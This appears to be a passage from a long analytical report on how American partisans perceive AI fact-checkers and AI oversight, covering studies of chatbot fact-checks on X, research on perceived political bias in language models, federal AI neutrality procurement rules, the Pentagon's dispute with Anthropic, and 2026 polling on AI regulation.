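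The chatbots agreed on only 52.6 per cent of the posts that both rated. On 13.6 per cent, one called the claim true and the other false. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's verdict therefore has roughly a one-in-seven chance of getting the opposite answer from the other. People have little reason to accept an unwelcome verdict as legitimate when another AI may quickly contradict it.

Renault and colleagues also compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok matched the humans' ratings 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the humans matched one another only 64 per cent of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can use outside X did better, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly below the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Grok's weaker results on X may be due more to how X had set up the chatbot than to the underlying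 model.

The study ended with an experiment on 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other research. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a verdict when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

These requests may also be displacing the bridging system. Indicator cites a separate study by Zhou and Hou, who used Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch to project activity for the three months after. People requested, wrote and rated significantly fewer notes than projected. The drop could have other causes, but if Grok is responsible, X's users are moving from bridging to a system in which each side picks its own checker.

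### The belief that machines are impartial

Psychologists use the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that machines are more objective and precise than people. This assumption is the usual explanation for why an AI label might calm partisans, and many people hold it. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove disputed posts or leave them up, attributing each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Afterwards, 51 per cent of participants chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, and 28 per cent chose the experts.

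But people can think a machine is impartial without trusting it. Only 30 per cent called the algorithm the most trustworthy, while 34 per cent called it the least trustworthy, almost as many as chose the contractor. Many said that an algorithm can't follow context, and 16 per cent worried that the company might have built in its own biases. The algorithm's supporters often attached conditions, such as human oversight or a right to appeal to a person.

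Pan and colleagues measured legitimacy more directly than most researchers in this field. For each decision, they asked participants whether they were satisfied with it, whether the decision-maker was trustworthy and could be fair, whether Facebook should keep using that decision-maker, and whether it should be the authority on such questions. On the resulting scale, which had a range of 20 points, experts scored 1.8 points above the algorithm and 1.7 above the jury. The jurors were random users, with no guarantee of political balance. Such balance helped juries in the later study by Martel and colleagues.

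Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who had made it. People who strongly agreed and people who strongly disagreed differed by about 7.4 points, four times the experts' lead over the algorithm. One of the five questions asked about satisfaction with the decision, which is nearly the same thing as agreeing with it, but the results were consistent when the researchers analysed each question separately. The greater weight of agreement seems to conflict with Tyler's research, in which fair procedure mattered more than winning. However, Pan and colleagues gave participants only a short description of each process and no chance to state their case.

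The effect of party was unclear. Political affiliation was related to legitimacy overall, but no two groups differed significantly. A sample of 93 people is too small to detect anything except a large difference. Some participants wrote that they expected the experts to be liberal.

People's beliefs about machines can also lower their trust in an AI judge. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that trust in an AI fact-checker among 291 Americans depended on two beliefs, that algorithms are objective and that they lack human judgment. Participants thought about the lack of human judgment more often when the checker weighed evidence than when it looked for telltale features of fake news, even though they understood the evidence-based method better. An AI judge that explains its evidence may therefore remind some readers that a machine is doing a job they associate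 with people.

Research on government suggests that how impartial people think an AI is can depend on whose policy is in place. In *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, liberals were more willing to accept AI in policy-making, and thought it more impartial, when the existing policy was conservative. Conservatives did the same when the policy was liberal. Each side apparently valued AI as a way to disrupt the other side's policies. *Ad Machina* starts from the related idea that people will rank an AI below their own party's politicians but above the other party's. If that is right, support for an AI overseer could shift from one party's voters to the other's whenever an election changes who is in power, even if the overseer stays the same.

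Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, give another reason for doubt. More than 60 per cent of their participants wanted an algorithm instead of a human to decide how to redistribute money, but concern about human bias didn't drive that choice. In the courtroom, by contrast, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one. A hearing and a more understandable decision narrowed the difference, and a platform could offer both to people who appeal, whatever their party.

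### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in at least five ways that might explain their results: when they took place, whether they named the AI, what the posts were about, what the researchers measured and who took part.

Hegemann suggests that **date** explains the difference. She cites a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which an AI label made Republicans more willing to share false posts, and notes that AI has since become better and more familiar. Shan, Wattal and Thatcher also used news from 2020 and 2022, so their conservatives may have been thinking of cruder systems. The age of the AI does matter when participants read its actual verdicts. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, while human checks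 did. He, Horne and Nevo note that the version of ChatGPT used in that experiment had labelled only 15 per cent of true headlines as true. But the results of the label experiments don't follow their dates, since an AI label helped in the 2023 study but not in the 2026 study about attacks on journalists.

**Naming the system** explains the split over Grok well, but a product name alone isn't enough to divide partisans. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) gave 1,000 people political headlines with ChatGPT's assessment of their accuracy, with ratings of media bias from the service GroundNews, or with neither. ChatGPT's assessments had fairly even effects across the political spectrum, whereas the GroundNews ratings were less persuasive to conservatives. ChatGPT assessed accuracy and GroundNews assessed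 political leaning, so the difference may be due to what was assessed rather than who assessed it. A name seems to divide people when they already associate it with a side, as they do Grok with Elon Musk.

Such associations can have a basis in fact. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports a test in which Grok, when forced to choose, nearly always picked Republicans and OpenAI's GPT nearly always picked Democrats. Names can also acquire new associations. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT changed fewer minds after a warning that it was biased. National loyalties may have a similar effect, since *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* found that people judged flagged news differently depending on whether the AI checker was American or Chinese. But differences in naming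 can't explain why experiments that used only the label "AI" reached conflicting results.

Differences in topic explain little of the variation in results. Moon and Kahlor found that AI labels reduced partisan bias on scientific issues, while Shan, Wattal and Thatcher, who tested posts on topics including climate change and vaccines, found no extra benefit among conservatives. Attacks on the press may be a special case, because defending a news outlet in a fact-check means taking sides in a long quarrel between conservatives and journalists.

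Differences in **the outcome measured** explain more of the conflict. Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang compared people's reactions to welcome and unwelcome verdicts, and found that an AI label reduced the difference. Shan, Wattal and Thatcher compared progressives with conservatives, and found that progressives responded more to AI. Both findings could be true of the same people. A conservative might think an AI verdict less biased than an expert's and still believe the false story. A person might also call a chatbot left-wing and still accept its correction, as many did in the study by He, Horne and Nevo. However, the experiment on attacks against journalists measured credibility, as Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang did, and found no advantage for AI.

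**Sample size** may explain much of what remains. If the 645 participants in the 2023 experiment were spread evenly over four labels and over welcome and unwelcome verdicts, there were about 80 in each group. The difference between two partisan gaps then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{80}} \approx 0.22$$

standard deviations, so an AI label would have to change the gap by about 0.44 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. Hegemann's AI label beat the fact-checkers' label by less than 0.03. The two studies measured different things, but if typical effects are anywhere near as small as hers, experiments with a few hundred people will mostly report chance. Her own sample was large but younger and better educated than Republicans in general. Only a third were 50 or older, compared with 65 per cent of Republicans nationally.

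The most likely interpretation is that people who distrust experts accept a verdict slightly more readily when it is attributed to an unnamed AI than to human experts. On this reading, the difference shows up in some studies and not others because samples are small and the questions vary, and a partisan brand on the AI can cancel it.

### An experiment that could decide

A single large experiment could test most of these explanations. Researchers would recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and show them verdicts, a few of them wrong, against both parties' posts under five labels: no source, experts, an unnamed AI, Perplexity and Grok. Every participant would answer the same questions about belief, trust, perceived bias and the checker's right to decide.

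The researchers would need about 784 people from each party for each label, or 7,840 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in the partisan gap. The 2025 study of perceived slant had more participants than that, at 10,007, and the researchers would need fewer people if each person judged several posts.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If the choice of outcome matters, the AI label will change perceived bias but not belief when the same people judge the same posts. If naming the AI matters, both parties will react similarly to the unnamed AI and to Perplexity, but differently to Grok. If topic matters, results will differ between posts about health and posts about elections. To test the effect of date, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment a year later with the same posts, ideally ones that were still topical.

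Such an experiment would still study bystanders, as nearly all of these studies do. The woman who wrote the identification post has more at stake than someone paid a few dollars to rate it. To study people like her, a platform could have both its AI judge and a panel of experts check a sample of posts. Where the two agree, the platform could choose at random which one to name in the notice to the author, and the notice would be true either way. It could then count how many Democrats and Republicans edit the post, appeal or leave.

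## Responding when politicians call AI systems biased

Participants in the source-label experiments judged an AI that nobody had recently attacked. On a real platform, a voter may see a "checked by AI" label the day after her senator called that AI a tool of the other party. The company then has to decide whether to dispute the accusation, change the AI or withdraw it.

### What an accusation costs

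DiGiuseppe and Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, measured how much calling an AI biased reduces its ability to change people's minds. In December 2025 and early January 2026, they asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a citizen. All 2,144 people in the final sample held at least one of these misconceptions. Each person discussed one of their own with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, in a three-round conversation. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible without making up evidence.

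Just before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random. One group saw a blank screen. Another read a general notice that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts, and that people should treat it as a helpful tool, not the final word. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read about progressive websites, and Democrats read about cable news and X. The fourth group read the same warning, along with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party (Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi).

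Participants rated their agreement with the misconception from 0 to 4 before and after talking to ChatGPT.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| General notice that AI can be biased | about 1.17 | about 2% |
| Warning of bias against the participant's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

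The last figure comes from comparing the fourth group with the first:

$$\frac{1.20 - 0.86}{1.20} = \frac{0.34}{1.20} \approx 28\%$$

The margin of error is 16 to 40 per cent. ChatGPT still changed minds after the strongest warning, but the share of people who gave up their belief completely fell from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

Both Democrats and Republicans reacted to the warning. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, though the difference could easily be chance. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against them, so they may have had less confidence to lose. Strong partisans reacted no more than weak ones.

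The warned participants stayed engaged. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than the group with no message, and an AI judge that compared the transcripts found little sign that they were more dismissive. The theory of motivated reasoning predicts this response. The strongest warning also affected views beyond the conversation, reducing support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by 0.24 standard deviations and trust in AI chatbots generally by 0.10.

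These results come from one short conversation with one model. He, Horne and Nevo found that a fact-checking chatbot's apparent politics had little effect on whether people accepted its corrections. People may resist an AI more when it tries to change their view on a policy than when they have asked it about a headline.

Everything the researchers told participants about Altman was true. He had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, so a critic from either party could make him look like an opponent by mentioning only one of the donations. Most large companies and many public boards have a history that critics could use in the same way. Behaving well won't protect overseers from accusations of bias, so they need to have a reply ready.

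### The federal rules on neutrality

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order is milder than the speech. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, and doesn't regulate what companies sell to private customers. The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be nonpartisan, and forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A supplier can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing,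 for example, the model's standing instructions. If a supplier breaks the contract and doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time, it must pay for removing the system.

But the order describes the problem in one party's terms. The only "ideological dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and all its examples are of models going too far in that direction, such as one that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in pictures. A model with a conservative slant would also break the neutrality principle, but the order doesn't mention one.

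In December 2025, the director of the Office of Management and Budget turned the order into guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The guidance restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, help for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. For these tests, the guidance suggests pairs of prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic had published a few weeks earlier, but it sets no minimum score. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It lapses after two years unless the director extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting suppliers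 evaluate themselves.

Agencies wrote these rules into their purchasing during 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory procurement policies in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, published a draft contract clause in March. Its wording, quoted in the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), brought back the reference to DEI. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that technology companies objected to a later draft, including its "unbiased AI principles".

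GSA's final clause mostly drops that phrase. It calls for "reasonable efforts" by suppliers to make a model answer factually, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. However, the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October. The next day, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the original principles was mandatory and gave them template contract language, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

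A supplier therefore knows that the government may test its model, but not what result would pass. Another law firm, Baker Botts, complained that the March draft let the government use benchmarks it would not disclose. Secret tests are a poor way to settle an accusation of bias, because the supplier's critics and defenders can't check the result.

Criticism from the left is mostly about discrimination and AI companies' political donations. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who warned in 2019 that human bias "gets automated" when nobody addresses it. They also cite research that found racial and gender bias in AI summaries of political news, and mention QuitGPT, a campaign by left-wing organisers that grew out of anger at donations from AI companies and their executives. Brookings asked what the order's ban on dogmas "such as DEI" means in practice,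 since it surely can't require algorithms to discriminate.

A developer can't satisfy both sides with one change. Baker Botts pointed out that companies test their systems for bias against racial and other groups, as state laws increasingly require, and that federal officials could treat those tests as forbidden ideology.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious clash so far was over military use of a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up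 most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, and on 3 March he made the designation formal.

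Officials gave different reasons in different places. In the private meeting, Hegseth's argument was about control. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never have "any veto power". Trump's post combined party politics with security, accusing the company of putting troops in danger. The formal determination cited only supply-chain risk. In court, the government argued that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

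"Woke" seems to have meant the company's refusal. None of this was a finding that Claude's answers leaned left, and the district court noted that, outside the argument over restrictions, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback about Claude's performance. The ultimatum was about the "any lawful use" terms, though the Pentagon did have a separate interest in slant. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a January memo in which Hegseth ordered both those terms and benchmarks for "model objectivity."

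The district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also thought officials' behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. They had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and kept negotiating for a contract afterwards. The court concluded that the officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government, though the department remained free to choose another supplier.

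The security argument has serious defenders. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) replied that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. A federal appeals court in Washington was also more receptive, ruling for the government on 25 September in its review of a parallel designation under a different law. It found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). One of the three judges dissented, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

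Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands for now.

The documents support describing this as a dispute about control and public criticism. Officials defended their side legally on security grounds, while the president presented the dispute to voters as a partisan one. Few people who read a post about a "woke company" will look up what the dispute was about. An overseer can therefore get a partisan reputation from a decision unrelated to party politics, such as declining to approve a use it thinks unsafe.

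### How a new issue becomes partisan

AI policy was less divided between 2019 and 2022, when members of both parties in American state legislatures often voted for the same AI bills. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this period in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and examined the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four triggers that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to.

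Idaho's law on software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial shows how the way a problem is defined can affect support for a bill. The original bill required proof that such tools were free of bias. At the committee hearing, supporters spoke of racial bias and opponents denied that it existed. The bill's Republican sponsor responded by arguing for transparency instead, and the bill narrowly got out of committee. He then offered to amend it. The amended bill dropped the proof requirement, required companies to open their tools to public inspection, and passed unanimously.

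In Illinois, the choice of policy tool affected whether AI rules kept support from both parties. A 2019 law passed with bipartisan support. It required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race lost the support of a small group of Republicans, although it had no enforcement provisions. In the survey, 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation of AI, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

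Differences in who took part in the debates may explain why one Colorado law split the parties more than another. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The next year, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, the industry was divided, and more Republicans voted in favour. Republican and Democratic legislators in the survey also differed most over listening to private companies, which Republicans ranked a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did, but both parties were equally willing to hear from academics on AI's ethical effects.

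The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept it from becoming just another fight about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", meaning that advocates look for the policy area where their proposal will meet least resistance. Resistance is harder to avoid in some areas. Among the legislators, 65 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, and the figures for police use of AI were 51 and 18 per cent. One of Anthropic's two restrictions was on autonomous weapons, a subject that had divided the parties years before anyone called the company woke.

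This is a small body of evidence. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted took part, and Republicans were somewhat over-represented. The case studies cover only bills that passed, and those bills differed in several ways at once, so nobody can be sure which trigger mattered most. The study period also ended before ChatGPT made AI a familiar subject. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted weak rules to prevent strong ones and Democrats accepted them as a first step.

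Their findings still help explain why "bias" is an awkward word for an overseer to use. It suggests unequal treatment of racial groups to many Democrats and DEI to many Republicans. Idaho got around this problem by letting everyone inspect the system without first requiring agreement on what was wrong with it. This won votes in both parties but dropped the requirement that the tools be shown to be fair. An overseer that publishes its tests can avoid this loss by stating which results would lead it to make changes.

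### What an accused overseer can do

Suppose a Republican senator says the AI judge that flagged the identification post protects Democrats. The platform needs to check whether this is true before it replies. Most American tests have found that chatbots lean left, so a flat denial could easily be wrong.

**Publishing tests** is the easiest response. The most relevant evidence is the 2026 experiment on political attacks against news outlets, in which explaining how the fact-checkers had worked narrowed the partisan gap in credibility. Admitting the possibility of error also seems safe, because the general notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment barely lowered ChatGPT's ratings. But they didn't test a reply to an accusation, so we don't know how much of the 0.34-point loss a good answer would recover. Publishing tests also doesn't prevent accusations, as Anthropic had released its even-handedness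 scores months before Trump called it "radical left".

Critics would find it harder to dismiss findings from **hostile auditors**. The platform could let the senator's allies choose half the test posts and grade the judge's verdicts on them, and let Democrats do the same with the other half. Mosleh and colleagues did something similar when they repeated their analysis of Twitter's suspensions using only Republicans' ratings of news sites, but they didn't measure whether this persuaded any Republicans. An auditor who wants a scandal can also usually find one bad verdict among thousands, so both sides should agree on the posts, the scoring and the acceptable margin before anyone sees the results.

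When a fair test confirms the charge of bias, the right response is to change the system. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that telling models to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, especially among Republicans. But their raters didn't know which model had written each answer. If a platform's AI judge already has a partisan reputation, its verdicts may improve without the complaining politician's supporters noticing. The platform would have to measure perceived slant again, this time telling raters that the verdicts are its own.

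**Declining to answer** can make sense for a chatbot when someone asks which party to vote for, but OpenAI's own test counts refusing without good reason as a form of bias. An AI judge that declines leaves posts unlabelled. If it withdraws only from the subjects that one party complains about, that party's false posts on those subjects stay up without a warning. The experiments on source labels and perceived slant didn't measure whether accusers trust an AI more after it steps back, so it's uncertain whether the platform would gain anything in return.

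### How yielding can create a new slant

A platform can become biased even if it corrects only genuine mistakes. Suppose its judge wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 true posts from each party. After the senator's speech, Republicans complain about 40 of their 50 and Democrats about 10 of theirs. The platform removes every mistaken flag it receives a complaint about, which leaves 10 true Republican posts and 40 true Democratic posts flagged. If engineers then retrain the judge on the corrected cases, it may learn to flag true Democratic posts more often than true Republican ones.

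Government pressure can work in the same way. Vought's guidance requires agencies to let their staff report outputs that break the neutrality principle, and staff who have read the executive order have been told to look for DEI. A developer that fixes whatever they report will mostly remove left-wing slant. It would also have reason to overcorrect, because GSA can suspend a model at any time and for reasons the supplier can't fully predict. The next administration might use the same wording against right-wing slant.

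Some models may already have overcorrected on particular subjects, as Grok perhaps did on transgender rights. A developer under pressure to improve an average slant score could do this on purpose, which would give users on both sides a reason to complain.

Complaints still deserve attention, since most American tests suggest that conservatives have had a real grievance. The federal order doesn't require a tilt to the right, and it lets suppliers meet part of the neutrality principle through disclosure. The platform can protect itself by checking each complaint against a similar post from the other side. If the woman who wrote about the 90,000 voters wins her appeal because her wording was only loose, the platform should check whether its judge flagged the Republican's equally loose post about the old law, and clear that one too, even if he never complained.

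## Reading the polls on AI rules and on who enforces them

State legislators in both parties often voted for the same AI bills until a bill became specific, and voters may behave similarly. In 2026, American pollsters repeatedly found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favoured regulating AI. How much this support helps an oversight body depends on what the pollsters asked. Polls on AI mix three questions: whether people want rules, which rules they want, and whom they trust to enforce them. The woman who wrote about the 90,000 voters might want the government to regulate AI judges and test them before every election, but still reject any test run by a Republican president's officials.

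### Whether people want rules

Agreement is broadest on whether to regulate AI more. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive pollster Navigator Research, found in October that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less. The share wanting more had risen six points since December 2025. It was 74 per cent among Democrats, 61 per cent among Republicans and 56 per cent among independents. Even among people who said they loved the technology, 57 per cent wanted more regulation.

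Pollsters that aren't progressive also got that result. A month earlier, Rasmussen Reports, whose polls conservatives often cite, found in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* that nearly two-thirds of voters supported government regulation. Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on 5 October. Their main finding, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), was that most voters want the government to write new regulations. In the same poll, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans favoured stricter regulation, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

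A fourth poll, often cited alongside these, covered a slightly different question, the pace of AI development. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. People who hold this view may still not want the government involved.

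People with very different views can also agree on "more" or "stricter" regulation. Congress had passed no law regulating AI when these polls took place, so someone who wanted one mild disclosure rule and someone who wanted to ban the largest models could both ask for more regulation. Most people also did not give AI much priority. In Navigator's October poll, 21 per cent put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61 per cent for inflation and the cost of living. The share choosing AI had still tripled from 7 per cent the previous December.

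### Which rules they want

The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 68 per cent agreed that the government should set up a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before companies could release them widely. Support was 76 per cent among Democrats, 64 per cent among Republicans and 63 per cent among independents.

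The 4.2-point margin of error applies to the whole sample. If each party supplied about 350 respondents, the margin is about 7 points for each party and about 10 for the difference between them. The true gap could then be anywhere from 2 to 22 points, though the finding of a majority in both parties is fairly reliable.

The two majorities may not have agreed to the same thing. Eight days before the survey began, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a government security review. A Republican could have taken "formal review process" to mean the president's plan, and a Democrat could have taken it to mean a compulsory replacement. The phrase also covers rules as different as a review that can block a release and one that ends in a private letter to the company.

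Questions about broad goals have the same weakness. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, with a margin of error of 4 points and no sponsor named in its results. Respondents chose what they prioritised most "when it comes to AI". Safety was chosen by 80 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans, and innovation by 10 and 18 per cent. Agreement between the parties was unusually close for an American poll, but respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for safety.

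Democrats and Republicans diverge when a rule has a drawback that matters more to one party. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on either. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans gave more weight to growing the economy and competing with countries like China, while Democrats gave more to limiting environmental harm. Trump has argued against slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. A poll question about slowing AI that doesn't mention China therefore omits the main argument Republicans will hear against it.

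Reuters and Ipsos found that 56 per cent of voters supported limits on building data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Support was 69 per cent among Democrats but only 43 per cent among Republicans, even though a majority of Republicans in the same poll supported stricter AI regulation in general.

### Whom they trust to enforce the rules

Between 24 and 30 March 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 3,605 adults how far they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States a lot or some. A third of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats said the same of the EU, so Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country. Most people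 in both parties distrusted China.

| Share who... | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| want more regulation | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| want stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | 商傳媒 |
| support formal review of advanced models | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram |
| put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| support limits on data centres | 69% | 43% | 商傳媒 |
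| trust the United States to regulate AI | 36% | 54% | Anderson and Bishop |
| trust the EU to regulate AI | 54% | about 33% | Anderson and Bishop |
| approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |

The gap between the parties can be about as wide on rules as on trust. They were 19 points apart on stricter regulation and 18 points apart on trusting the United States. Majorities in both parties want regulation, with support higher among Democrats. But they split on trust, which most Republicans expressed, while 56 per cent of Democrats said they had little or none. Under this administration, Democrats have been keener than Republicans on rules but have had less faith in the government that would enforce them.

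Leaving enforcement to the companies would not avoid this problem. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. When Navigator's respondents picked up to three bodies that they would most trust to regulate AI, 21 per cent chose AI companies, and the same share chose an international organisation, such as one under the United Nations. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration was chosen by 33 per cent, and independent experts outside both government and the industry were the most popular choice, at 48 per cent. About one in six respondents trusted none of the bodies on the list.

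The poll doesn't establish whether a board of independent experts would satisfy both parties. Navigator's summary gives party figures for the question about more regulation but not for this one, so the 48 per cent could be mostly Democrats. Support also depends heavily on the word "independent", because each respondent can imagine experts she would consider independent. A real board has named members, whose careers, donations and old social media posts may make them look partisan.

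MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters in a Harris poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI. That is more than twice the share that chose a new federal agency in Navigator's poll. Part of the difference must be the format, since Navigator's agency had to compete with other bodies for three places, but the word "bipartisan" probably helped as well. Designers of an agency hope it will be bipartisan, and a question that already describes it that way can't test whether they would succeed. In July, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported "strong bipartisan support" for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test of AI developers. Before relying on that headline, a reader would need to know what powers the question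 gave the agency and who would run it.

Neither political party is trusted enough on AI to give an agency much credibility. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on the issue. A Rasmussen poll taken at nearly the same time gave Democrats a significant advantage. The results may differ because the polls used different samples or offered different answers. AP-NORC let people answer "neither" or "both equally", and more than half did.

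### Whether trust follows the White House

Pew's survey took place two months into Trump's second term, so some Republicans may have trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI because their own president was in charge. Pew can't tell from one survey whether this is so, but it could test the idea by asking the same question under a Democratic president. If trust depends on which party holds the White House, the two parties' figures should roughly swap.

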